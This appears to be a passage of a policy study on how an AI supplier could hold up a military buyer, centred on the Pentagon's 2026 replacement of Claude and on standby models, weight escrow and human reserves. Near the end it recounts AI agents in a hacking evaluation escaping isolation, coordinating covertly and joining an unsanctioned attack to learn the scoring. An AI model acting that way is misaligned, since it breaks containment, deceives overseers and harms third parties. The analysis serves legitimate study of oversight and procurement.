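When the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's model Claude in 2026, it announced in advance how long it would need to replace the model and later reported how long that took. Governments rarely do either with a military supplier. The two sides fought much of their dispute in public, so the case is no more typical than the other well-known ones. But its dates can be used to check how well people predicted the replacement time, and it is relevant to an AI-operated force, which would depend on products of the same kind.

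### One model on the classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contract documents, which The Intercept sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

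The Pentagon had four AI suppliers on paper, but only one on its classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model permitted to run in classified settings. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that the military used Claude through Amazon's top-secret cloud and a platform made by Palantir, a defence technology company.

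Palantir also operates the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Sources told the BBC, in a story MyJoyOnline reprinted as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, that analysts used Maven to organise satellite and drone imagery, and that Claude and other models then helped them identify possible targets. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* adds that Claude summarised long reports and helped staff find gaps in military supplies.

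Claude assisted people in this work and did not operate a force. If it had failed, analysts would have returned to slower methods. GZERO Media (2026) reported that language models let the military process five times as many targets a day, so without them analysts could have handled about a fifth as many. The fallback share *s* in the formula for the maximum concession would therefore be about 0.2 for that task.

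Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has claimed a much larger gain. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, he said that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. His company sells the product he was describing, but if he is even roughly right, the staff who could plan strikes by hand will soon be out of practice.

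### The two disputed limits

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took charge of its AI work in August 2025 and began to scrutinise Anthropic's contracts. The next month, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". In a court petition summarised by The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

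Michael argued that federal law and Pentagon policy already ruled out both uses. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes an interview in which he added that the country has to place some trust in its armed forces to act properly. He also wanted a supplier that would help the military make its weapons more autonomous over time. His example in WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) is a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, when a human operator might be unable to pick out the target by eye.

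Anthropic replied that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions. The company was refusing to supply Claude for two uses that, by Michael's own account, the Pentagon could not lawfully pursue anyway. The limits would therefore have restricted the Pentagon little at first, but they would have mattered if the law or Pentagon policy changed, or if the two sides disagreed about what counted as autonomous.

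Anthropic and the Pentagon had already disagreed about an actual operation. In January 2026 Palantir used Claude during the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Albergotti reports that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role, and that a Palantir executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern. Michael said he then wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a task in the next fight. He told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and Fortune quotes him as saying that the Pentagon's leaders realised they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

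Michael has since said that Anthropic's restrictions covered far more than two uses. He told a Senate hearing that the terms of service also ruled out battlefield management, directing the interception of a drone and developing weapons (transcript in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon’s Decision*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office). This need not contradict Anthropic's account, because Michael was describing the terms still in force, while Anthropic was describing what it had offered in a new agreement that the Pentagon turned down.

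Anthropic was therefore not holding up the government, since it was trying to keep limits it already had. Claude itself demanded nothing.

### Seven months instead of six

On 24 February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". The company refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

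Predictions of how disruptive and slow it would be to replace Claude varied widely. Before the break, a senior official conceded that it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Michael later told a conference that he expected minimal disruption because the Pentagon was already adopting other models, MeriTalk reported. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). People who spoke to Reuters said that recertifying replacements for secure networks could take months, and 12 to 18 months for some systems, according to a summary by Particle News.

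Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, and a spokesperson told MeriTalk the same.

| Forecast or report | Time |
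|---|---|
| Stanley's forecast for starting the transition | More than a month from 17 March |
| Official deadline | About 180 days from 27 February |
| Reuters' sources on recertifying the slowest systems | 12 to 18 months |
| Michael reports that 90% has moved | 195 days from 27 February |
| Pentagon confirms that use has ended | 220 days from 27 February |

The Pentagon finished about 40 days late, which is close to its target by the standards of military programmes. But 220 days is the time it took to remove Claude. Replacing Claude also requires a substitute that works as well, and an office that switched Claude off without a substitute would still count as finished. This may have happened with some of the systems that were forecast to need 12 to 18 months, or the forecast may have been too pessimistic. Michael's 90% is also hard to interpret because he did not say whether he meant systems,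 users or tasks.

The Pentagon could also turn to its three other suppliers, which had held contracts since the previous July and whose models were already running on its unclassified systems. xAI received approval for classified use in the last week of February, before the deadline expired. A government that had to find a new supplier after a break would probably need much longer.

The Pentagon may not have completely stopped using Claude, either. On 20 November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that it was not using it "for sort of war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer is narrower than the October statement that the department had stopped using the company's products.

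### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago". If that means at least two months, the military removed Claude from its most important intelligence platform within about four and a half months of the order. Sankar also said the replacement had already happened and had not disrupted operations.

The BBC's sources, by contrast, said the military was still using Claude in the week before 5 October, for intelligence gathering and for operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude would have been difficult to remove quickly because it was so deeply integrated into Maven. She took the October date as evidence that such models are "not just plug and play". If Maven had moved off Claude by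 July, however, that integration cannot explain why the Pentagon needed until October.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the BBC's story doesn't say exactly when Claude was used through Maven. The main Maven service could have changed models by the summer while some units kept older tools that relied on Claude. Michael and Sankar had an interest in describing a smooth transition. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, some of whom may have known how the system worked in spring but not in September. The figure of four and a half months is an official claim that can't be confirmed without records from Maven.

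### Where the time went

Installing another model is probably the quickest part of a replacement. Maven sent material to more than one language model, and Palantir could direct requests to a new one once it was available on the same network. Even so, Stanley expected the Pentagon to need more than a month before it could begin.

Security approval takes longer because it depends on reviewers as well as engineers. Even a model that millions of people use on the public internet needs permission to run on a secret network, and each system that relies on it may need permission too. The estimate of 12 to 18 months was for this step. A government can get the approval before any dispute begins, but the Pentagon had not, although it had signed with three other companies seven months earlier.

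Staff and contractors also had to rebuild their workflows. Their instructions for Claude might produce worse results with another model, and they would have to check the new answers before relying on them in targeting. Reuters' sources expected these rebuilds to be expensive. The more they used a model, the more they would have to rebuild, so the Pentagon would presumably have found the change harder if it had waited another two years.

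Some users also did not want to change their habits. According to Particle News, military staff and contractors considered Claude better for their work. Some units were slow to comply, and others planned to return to Claude if the two sides settled. A supplier can thus gain leverage without doing anything, because its customer's employees prefer its product.

By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. The comparison favoured the replacements, because the Pentagon had stopped accepting updates to Claude months earlier, when it blacklisted Anthropic.

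An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less positive about government AI. He said he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took him four hours on government systems. But he blamed the difference on features missing from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. He could not build agents there or connect the AI to his inbox, and a better model would not have changed that.

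### Pressure in both directions

Anthropic had unusual leverage on 27 February. The Pentagon was a day away from a war in which it intended to use Claude, and no other model could yet do the same work on its classified networks. A supplier seeking a concession could have threatened to end its service immediately.

Anthropic offered to keep working while the Pentagon replaced Claude. Amodei wrote in early March that the company had been discussing ways to "ensure a smooth transition", according to Fortune (2026), though Michael denied that any negotiation was under way. Trump evidently thought the company might be less cooperative, since he told it to "be helpful during this phase out period" when he announced the ban, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *'No domestic mass surveillance'*.

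Anthropic probably could not have switched Claude off. Michael testified that after the designation the Pentagon blocked all updates, and that the cloud provider hosting the model froze access so that nobody could change the code. The government later abandoned its claim in court that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic could still have withheld newer models and technical help, but the harm would have built up slowly, as it did when Israeli pilots skipped their training. The cloud provider was probably better placed than Anthropic to cause a sudden stoppage.

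Since Claude kept running, the Pentagon never had to fight without it. In the formula, the fallback share *s* was close to 1 throughout the seven months, and the government paid little more than the cost of conversion. The case therefore provides a rough replacement time but almost no evidence of what a government would concede if its provider stopped work on the first day.

The Pentagon's leverage came mostly from outside the contract. Before the deadline, it threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. It also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Together, the threats implied both that the Pentagon needed Claude and that Claude was too dangerous to keep using. Hegseth went ahead with the label, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for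 the Pentagon.

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. If so, the government made the provider's loss from a breakdown in negotiations at least ten times larger. A provider facing such a loss would be expected to make the concessions, and Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions, but it kept the last two. Its leaders may have valued those limits more than the money, feared the reaction of staff and customers, or expected the courts to remove the penalty. The company could also bear the loss, since it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion.

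In February one official told Axios that the Pentagon's firmness with Anthropic would also help it in its talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. At the hearing, Senator Kelly asked whether those companies had seen what happened to Anthropic and drawn the obvious conclusion. Michael said "absolutely not", then conceded that it might be true of OpenAI. If Anthropic's treatment did influence them, the Pentagon gained more from punishing Anthropic than the original contract was worth.

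### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws in early March, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation with a preliminary injunction in late March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it the required prior hearing, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

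The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Claude had refused some tasks for government users, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract permitted Claude's use in an overseas operation. The court reasoned that because Anthropic could enforce its contract through how it trained the model, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

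This reasoning applies to any supplier of trained models. A company that cannot switch off an installed model may still have built its own limits into the model, and the buyer might discover them only in use. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited. Because the developer could end the refusals, the Pentagon was dealing with a company and not with an AI system that had a position of its own.

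Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat. The ruling gives the state hold-up power over a supplier, because the state can change terms after the supplier has committed itself. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials predicted that companies would avoid adding safeguards and that the government could lose access to advanced AI. So far, the large AI companies have kept signing contracts, which counts against the second prediction, at least in the short run.

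Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that an appeals court had confirmed it. He gave the company's terms of service as the reason and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

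In September, Michael said that, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, it was a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". If that model had fallen behind its competitors, he said, soldiers would have been stuck with it. He would therefore have wanted several suppliers even if Anthropic had accepted every term.

### What the new suppliers agreed to

On the morning of 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he shared Anthropic's red lines. For a few hours, it looked as if OpenAI, the most obvious substitute for Anthropic, might refuse for the same reason. That night, Altman announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network.

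OpenAI says it kept the disputed limits. In a statement of principles published on 8 July and quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it says its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for high-stakes automated decisions. This looks stricter than Anthropic's position, since Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons only if they were *fully* autonomous and set no limit on high-stakes automated decisions.

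Yet Michael told the Senate that every other major AI company, including OpenAI, had accepted all lawful uses. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI's limits mostly repeat existing law and policy. When Altman announced the deal, he said the department agreed with the principles and already reflected them "in law and policy". If the limits do mostly repeat law and policy, the Pentagon might be able to loosen some of them by changing its own policy, which Anthropic's version would have prevented. The contract's exact wording would settle the matter, but the government heavily redacted many of the contract papers it released.

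The Pentagon sought a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI said the phrase was not in the final signed version of the contract, as reported in Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026).

OpenAI may also have kept more practical control than Anthropic had. It said in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Military Will Not Use Tech for Surveillance or Weaponry* (2026) that it retained "full discretion" over its safety systems, would supply its models only through the cloud and would keep its own cleared staff involved. These powers might let it block a use it considered a breach, whereas Anthropic's installed model was frozen and Anthropic had no access to it. If OpenAI's description is right, the supplier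 that replaced Anthropic after the contract dispute is better able to interrupt the Pentagon's service than Anthropic was.

The Pentagon is less exposed to such an interruption than it was in February, because OpenAI is one supplier among several. Sankar said that the replacements in Maven also include models from xAI and Google, along with Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run without going through Nvidia. According to Michael, these companies accepted all lawful uses, so the Pentagon could use one of their models for a task that OpenAI would not permit. The limits remaining in OpenAI's contract would then keep the company out of that task, but they may do little to restrict what the Pentagon does.

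## Would interchangeable AI models limit the leverage?

By the autumn of 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with several AI companies for its classified networks, so no single company could leave it without a model. How much this limits a company's leverage depends on how quickly another company's model could take over its work. Having several suppliers helps little if the person withholding the service is a general who controls the computers that run the models.

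### What makes one model replaceable by another

Suppose an air force uses an AI model to plan supply flights from weather reports, fuel stocks and repair records, and the plans go directly into its scheduling software. If that software can read only the first model's output, engineers will have to rewrite the software before a second model can take over. They can avoid this by using the same request and answer formats for every model. According to Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the Pentagon's AI memoranda of January 2026 favour "modular open architectures", which let engineers swap one part of a system without rebuilding the rest.

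The air force also needs its own copies of the data, past answers and the instructions its staff have written for the model. Otherwise, whoever holds them can make changing models slow and expensive. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, point out that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. Maven holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and language models are only some of its tools, so the Pentagon could replace those models and still depend on Palantir as much as before.

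A standby model is reliable only if it stays the same between the test and the emergency. An update can make the model refuse a task it used to do, or do it worse. A government can guard against this by insisting on a version that the developer may not change without permission, and on the right to return to an earlier version if an update causes problems.

Staff can test the standby model by giving it the same live tasks as the main model, without acting on its answers. If it completes 300 tasks and refuses none, they can be about 95% confident that it refuses fewer than 1% of such tasks. But if it refuses only an order that comes up once in 10,000 tasks, 300 tests would have a 97% chance of missing that. Tests run in peacetime may also leave out the orders that matter most in a war, because nobody gives those orders until then. In late October 2026, after the Pentagon had announced that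 it no longer used Claude, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

Security approval can take months even when everyone is willing. In December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they joined on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. Some of that time may have gone into adapting the products. Still, a government that began the process only after a dispute broke out could expect a similar wait, and its current provider would have the most leverage during that time.

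The best protection against a sudden cutoff is to hold the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and needs to run. With the weights, enough computers and some skilled engineers, a government can run the model without its developer. If the developer is unwilling to hand over its most valuable asset, a third party could keep a copy in escrow and release it if, say, the developer stopped its service during a war. The two sides could still disagree about whether that had happened, so the contract would need a test that the third party could apply within hours, without waiting for a court.

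### Keeping decisions with the state

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), written in response to the dispute over Claude, defines decision sovereignty as a state's control over six parts of an AI-supported decision: which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, which version runs, when the system refuses or escalates a case, what records it keeps, and who gives final approval. An officer who approves every strike can still lack this control if a supplier's model determines which options he sees.

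They also describe five channels through which a supplier can influence military decisions, even if it intends no harm. The last column of the table combines their proposals with the conditions above.

| Channel | How it works | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Policy injection | The supplier builds its own restrictions into the model or the terms of service | A substitute with different restrictions |
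| Version drift | The supplier changes the model, its safeguards or the conditions of access | Fixed versions and a right of return |
| Withdrawal leverage | The supplier suspends, narrows, delays or reprices access | A standby model or state-held weights |
| Audit asymmetry | Only the supplier can find out why the model refused or altered something | State-held records and independent tests |
| Normative drift through convenience | Staff come to expect only what the model will do | Regular work with other models |

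Only withdrawal leverage is hold-up in the ordinary sense, because the supplier can threaten to withdraw the model. The last channel may be the hardest to notice. If planners stop proposing operations that their usual model handles badly, the supplier has changed military policy without asking for anything, and there will be no record of a dispute.

Wei and Shu propose a layer of state-owned software between the models and the people who act on their answers. It sends each task to a model, converts the answer into a common format, checks it against the state's own rules and switches to a fallback if necessary. They suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. A ministry could test this by switching off its main model for a day.

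The paper is conceptual. Wei and Shu ran no experiment and withhold the details of their framework, the "Energetic Paradigm", as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot check whether the design would work. Shu works at an institute named after the framework.

It also has two limits for an AI-operated force. A layer of software can block an answer or send the task to another model, but it cannot make a model give an answer that its training leads it to refuse. And Wei and Shu require that no model's output directly trigger an attack. That rule suits a system that advises officers, but a force with 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile might be unable to follow it.

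### American rules against lock-in

The most detailed US rules on dependence on AI suppliers do not apply to weapons. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, told federal agencies to put protections against lock-in into their AI contracts. These can include knowledge transfer, data and models that the agency can move elsewhere, and rights to code written under the contract. Agencies must be able to test a system regularly, for example every three or six months, on data that resembles their real work and that the supplier has never seen. Vought also encourages them to demand that the supplier restore the previous version when a new one falls short.

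He warns that suppliers can use pricing as well as technology to discourage switching. They can require minimum spending, offer discounts for exclusivity or tie one product to another. These are artificial switching costs, like those Gillette created by redesigning its razors.

Vought's memorandum excludes intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system. A civilian agency buying mail-sorting software therefore has more detailed protection than a military command buying targeting software.

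Military systems come under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed after the break with Anthropic. It requires the national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract can forbid a company to do this, but the company will still be able to if the model runs on a cloud it controls. OpenAI's cloud-only agreement, as the company describes it, is therefore hard to reconcile with the memorandum unless the terms have since changed.

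The President also gave the agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. He told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but allowed exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it. The exceptions are there because the government may still need a supplier it has already decided to drop. By Klein and colleagues' reasoning, that is when a supplier is most tempted to make a last demand.

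Congress was considering further changes in the summer of 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill. Both would make government purpose rights the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government share a company's technical data with another contractor for government work. But the Senate version does not address how they would apply to subcontractors and commercial suppliers. That could be a large gap, since the military used Claude partly through Palantir's platform. The House bill would also create a framework to speed up the installation and security approval of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

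Other rules could reduce the number of possible substitutes. In October, the Pentagon issued standard contract terms requiring "unbiased AI". A company has 15 business days to respond after receiving written notice that an output may violate the terms, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Lyskawa (2026) reports that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly, which could deter smaller contractors from competing. If so, the Pentagon would depend more on the few large companies that can afford the legal costs.

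### What happens to a company's threat

Having several suppliers weakens a company's threat to leave only if the others can do its work. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* lists eight companies with agreements for classified networks: the four in its title, Amazon, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet released a model.

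Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), a commentary that favours the approach, describes most of these companies as supplying different layers of one system. OpenAI and Google provide the most advanced models, Nvidia the computing hardware, SpaceX the communications, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon the means to run the system at scale. Google could replace OpenAI, but neither could replace SpaceX. In Hart and Moore's yacht example, everyone whose agreement is necessary can claim a share of the proceeds. If each layer had only one possible supplier, dividing the system among more companies would give more of them a chance to hold up the government.

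In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, the programme that led to the Maven Smart System, after thousands of its employees protested. Google wanted nothing in return for staying, so this was a refusal rather than hold-up. Palantir quickly took over the contract, which shows that the Pentagon could find another AI supplier. The drawback was that Palantir later ended up owning a platform that the military now uses in many of its targeting operations.

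If the state holds a model's weights, the company can't cut off access, but it can still withhold updates and technical help. Suppose the model keeps running, but the share of the necessary work it can do falls by 2 percentage points a month as enemies adapt. Over a replacement time of 24 months, the average shortfall would be 24%. With the earlier numbers, the maximum concession *M* would be 200 + 24 × 0.24 × 100 = 776, compared with 2,600 if the company could switch the model off and the government had no fallback. The company would keep some leverage, but the government would have time to look for a substitute before the harm became serious.

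### Commanders and the models themselves

A general who commands the people who guard the data centre and operate the switch controls the spare models in practice. Wei and Shu treat the state as a single party, so their "state-owned" layer could be under either the minister's or the officers' control. The White House memorandum likewise protects military systems against companies and adversaries, but not against the military's own commanders.

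Interchangeable models might strengthen a commander. A general whose force runs on AI does not need his soldiers' cooperation, and he could try one model after another until he found one that obeyed him. The government could reduce this danger by requiring a civilian official to approve any change of model and by keeping a standby model under another ministry. That would be a form of counterbalancing, which can provoke the commanders it is meant to restrain.

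When the AI systems themselves are the provider, holding the weights does not help the government much, because a copy of a model will generally refuse what the original refuses. The government's own engineers could try to retrain an open model such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which TechSpot notes outsiders can inspect and modify. But if the developer had already failed to end the refusal, its engineers would probably do no better, so the government would need a different model that would do the work.

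### Whether the substitute would refuse as well

Models from different companies might refuse the same order because they learned from similar material. Most of the evidence that models are similar concerns their mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had become known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in exact proportion. Possible reasons include overlapping internet training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures.

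These figures are less striking than they look, because both models' errors depend on the same outcome. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two models picked every forecast at random between 0% and 100%, and half the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data.

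*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Its largest set of results covers 349 models. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, basic architecture or similar size. On one benchmark, two closely related models from Meta gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. A government should therefore not count two versions of one company's model as separate sources.

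More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, which is a problem for a government that wants a capable backup. One innocent explanation is that good models fail mostly on questions that are ambiguous or have a faulty answer key, which any model would be likely to get marked wrong.

How researchers run a test can also make models appear similar. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. When one model answered each question independently, Ali detected no such groups. They appeared when all the questions in a test run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest common pattern apart from overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B.

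None of these results concerns refusals. Developers choose many of their models' refusals, so two models that make similar mistakes could refuse quite different requests. Company policies are probably a better guide to whether models would refuse the same order, and a government can read much of them before signing. TechSpot reports that several of the companies with classified agreements have said their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If those policies are binding in practice, the companies could all refuse the same order without discussing it. The Pentagon says the companies have accepted all lawful uses. If so, this overlap may matter little.

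Companies can also come under the same pressure at once. Employees at several firms might object to the same war, as Google's did to Project Maven, or one court ruling might bind all the firms. Standard contract terms could also make the models more alike, if every developer trained its model to meet the same requirements.

Coordination between the models would be harder to foresee. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

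This case is hypothetical, and models from different developers might have no reason to support each other. The government could reduce the risk by keeping the standby model disconnected, but then it could test that model on live tasks only if it had equipment that passed data in one direction.

Adding more standby models helps much less if they share a reason to refuse. In the earlier example, a single standby had a 10% chance of refusing along with the provider. If three standbys each had an independent 10% chance, all of them would refuse only 0.1% of the time. But if half of that 10% came from a common cause, such as a shared policy, the chance that all three refused would be about 5%, and it would stay near 5% however many more the government added. Going from one standby to three would then lower *M* from 530 to about 415, compared with about 302 if the refusals were independent.

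### What several models cost

A government has to pay for the computers, licences, staff and security approvals of a standby model that it hopes never to need. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of a dispute each year and an equal split, the first standby was worth about 52 a year. On the same assumptions, the second and third together would be worth about 6 a year if their refusals were independent, and about 3 if half the risk had a common cause. Most of the bargaining benefit therefore comes from having one good substitute. A government might still want more substitutes for other reasons, such as technical failures or specialised tasks.

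Each additional model also gives attackers another way in. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) describes a US defence law that requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it acquires, including source code and model weights. The dangers include data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model's training data. If each model had a 2% chance a year of being compromised, independently of the others, a government with four models would have about an 8% chance a year of at least one breach. The damage might be small if the compromised model was an idle standby with no access to weapons. Using several different models also makes a single attack less likely to disable the whole force.

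Federal News Network concedes that a system with many suppliers is harder to assemble and coordinate. A common format can also leave out whatever one model does especially well. If the main model can mark its plans on a live map and the standby can produce only text, the air force must either give up the map in daily use, which wastes some of the main model's ability, or lose it on the day of the switch, which makes the switch more disruptive.

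Toh and Mullins think the government should accept inefficiency and higher initial costs to rebuild its own expertise, particularly in managing the data that models use. Rebuilding that expertise would take years, but it would probably strengthen the government's bargaining position more than a fifth or sixth model would, because staff who understand the data can help install any substitute.

### A dependence that switching would not end

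In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that dependence on AI could become irreversible. Competition would push people to hand over one decision after another. Each step could look sensible, but eventually people would be unable to take the decisions back. If this argument is right, a government could easily switch between suppliers and still be unable to do without AI.

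Interchangeable models could even speed this up. A ministry that knows it can replace any one model has less reason to keep people who can do the work without AI, and it may trust AI with more of its defence. After some years, its officers might be unable to judge whether the standby model's plans were as good as the main model's. They would have to rely on another AI system to run the tests meant to keep suppliers honest.

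The argument is a forecast that is hard to test in advance. The Pentagon removed Claude in about seven months, which suggests that its early dependence on one model was reversible. But it moved most of the work to other models instead of returning it to people, so the episode is little evidence of whether a government could still give up AI altogether.

Irreversible dependence on AI would not by itself give any company more leverage, just as people's need for food does not let a single grocer charge what he likes while others are open. The danger is that every available model might decline an order, or that the models might act together. The government's replacement time would then be the time needed to retrain a model or rebuild a human force. Its maximum concession would return to roughly the level before it had a standby, or rise above that if the people it once relied on had left.

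## Would human reserves limit the leverage?

If every available AI model refused an order, a government could fall back only on people. It might prepare for this by keeping a human reserve of soldiers, planners and mechanics who could do part of an AI-operated force's work without the AI. The reserve could be weaker than that force as long as it prevented enough of the damage from the refusal until a replacement was ready.

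### Holding out, not matching

In the earlier example, a reserve that supplied 40% of the normal service for 24 months reduced the maximum concession *M* from 2,600 to 1,640. A reserve that supplied 80% for six months and then ran out of spare parts or rested crews would cover 20% of the service over the 24 months, so *M* would fall only to 2,120. If the 40% reserve needed three months to call up and retrain its members, *M* would be 1,760.

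The reserve should cover the tasks that matter most. Suppose an AI-operated force does ten jobs of equal size, but half the expected loss from having no defence would come from leaving one of them undone, such as protecting the capital against air attack. A reserve that could do only that job would supply a tenth of the service but prevent half the loss. In the formula, *s* should then be 0.5, which gives an *M* of 1,400.

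The US Navy deliberately maintains one such skill, celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The Naval Academy announced in 1998 that it would drop its course on the subject, but began teaching it again in 2015 because it feared that an enemy could disrupt the GPS satellites. With only a sextant, a clock and printed tables, a navigator can usually place a ship within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to aim a missile. GPS is accurate to a few metres.

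### What trained people cost

Mattock, Asch and colleagues (2019), in *The Relative Cost-Effectiveness of Retaining Versus Accessing Air Force Pilots*, compared the cost of training new US Air Force pilots with the cost of keeping existing ones. Sandboxx News' *How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot?* (2023) reproduces their estimates, in 2018 dollars:

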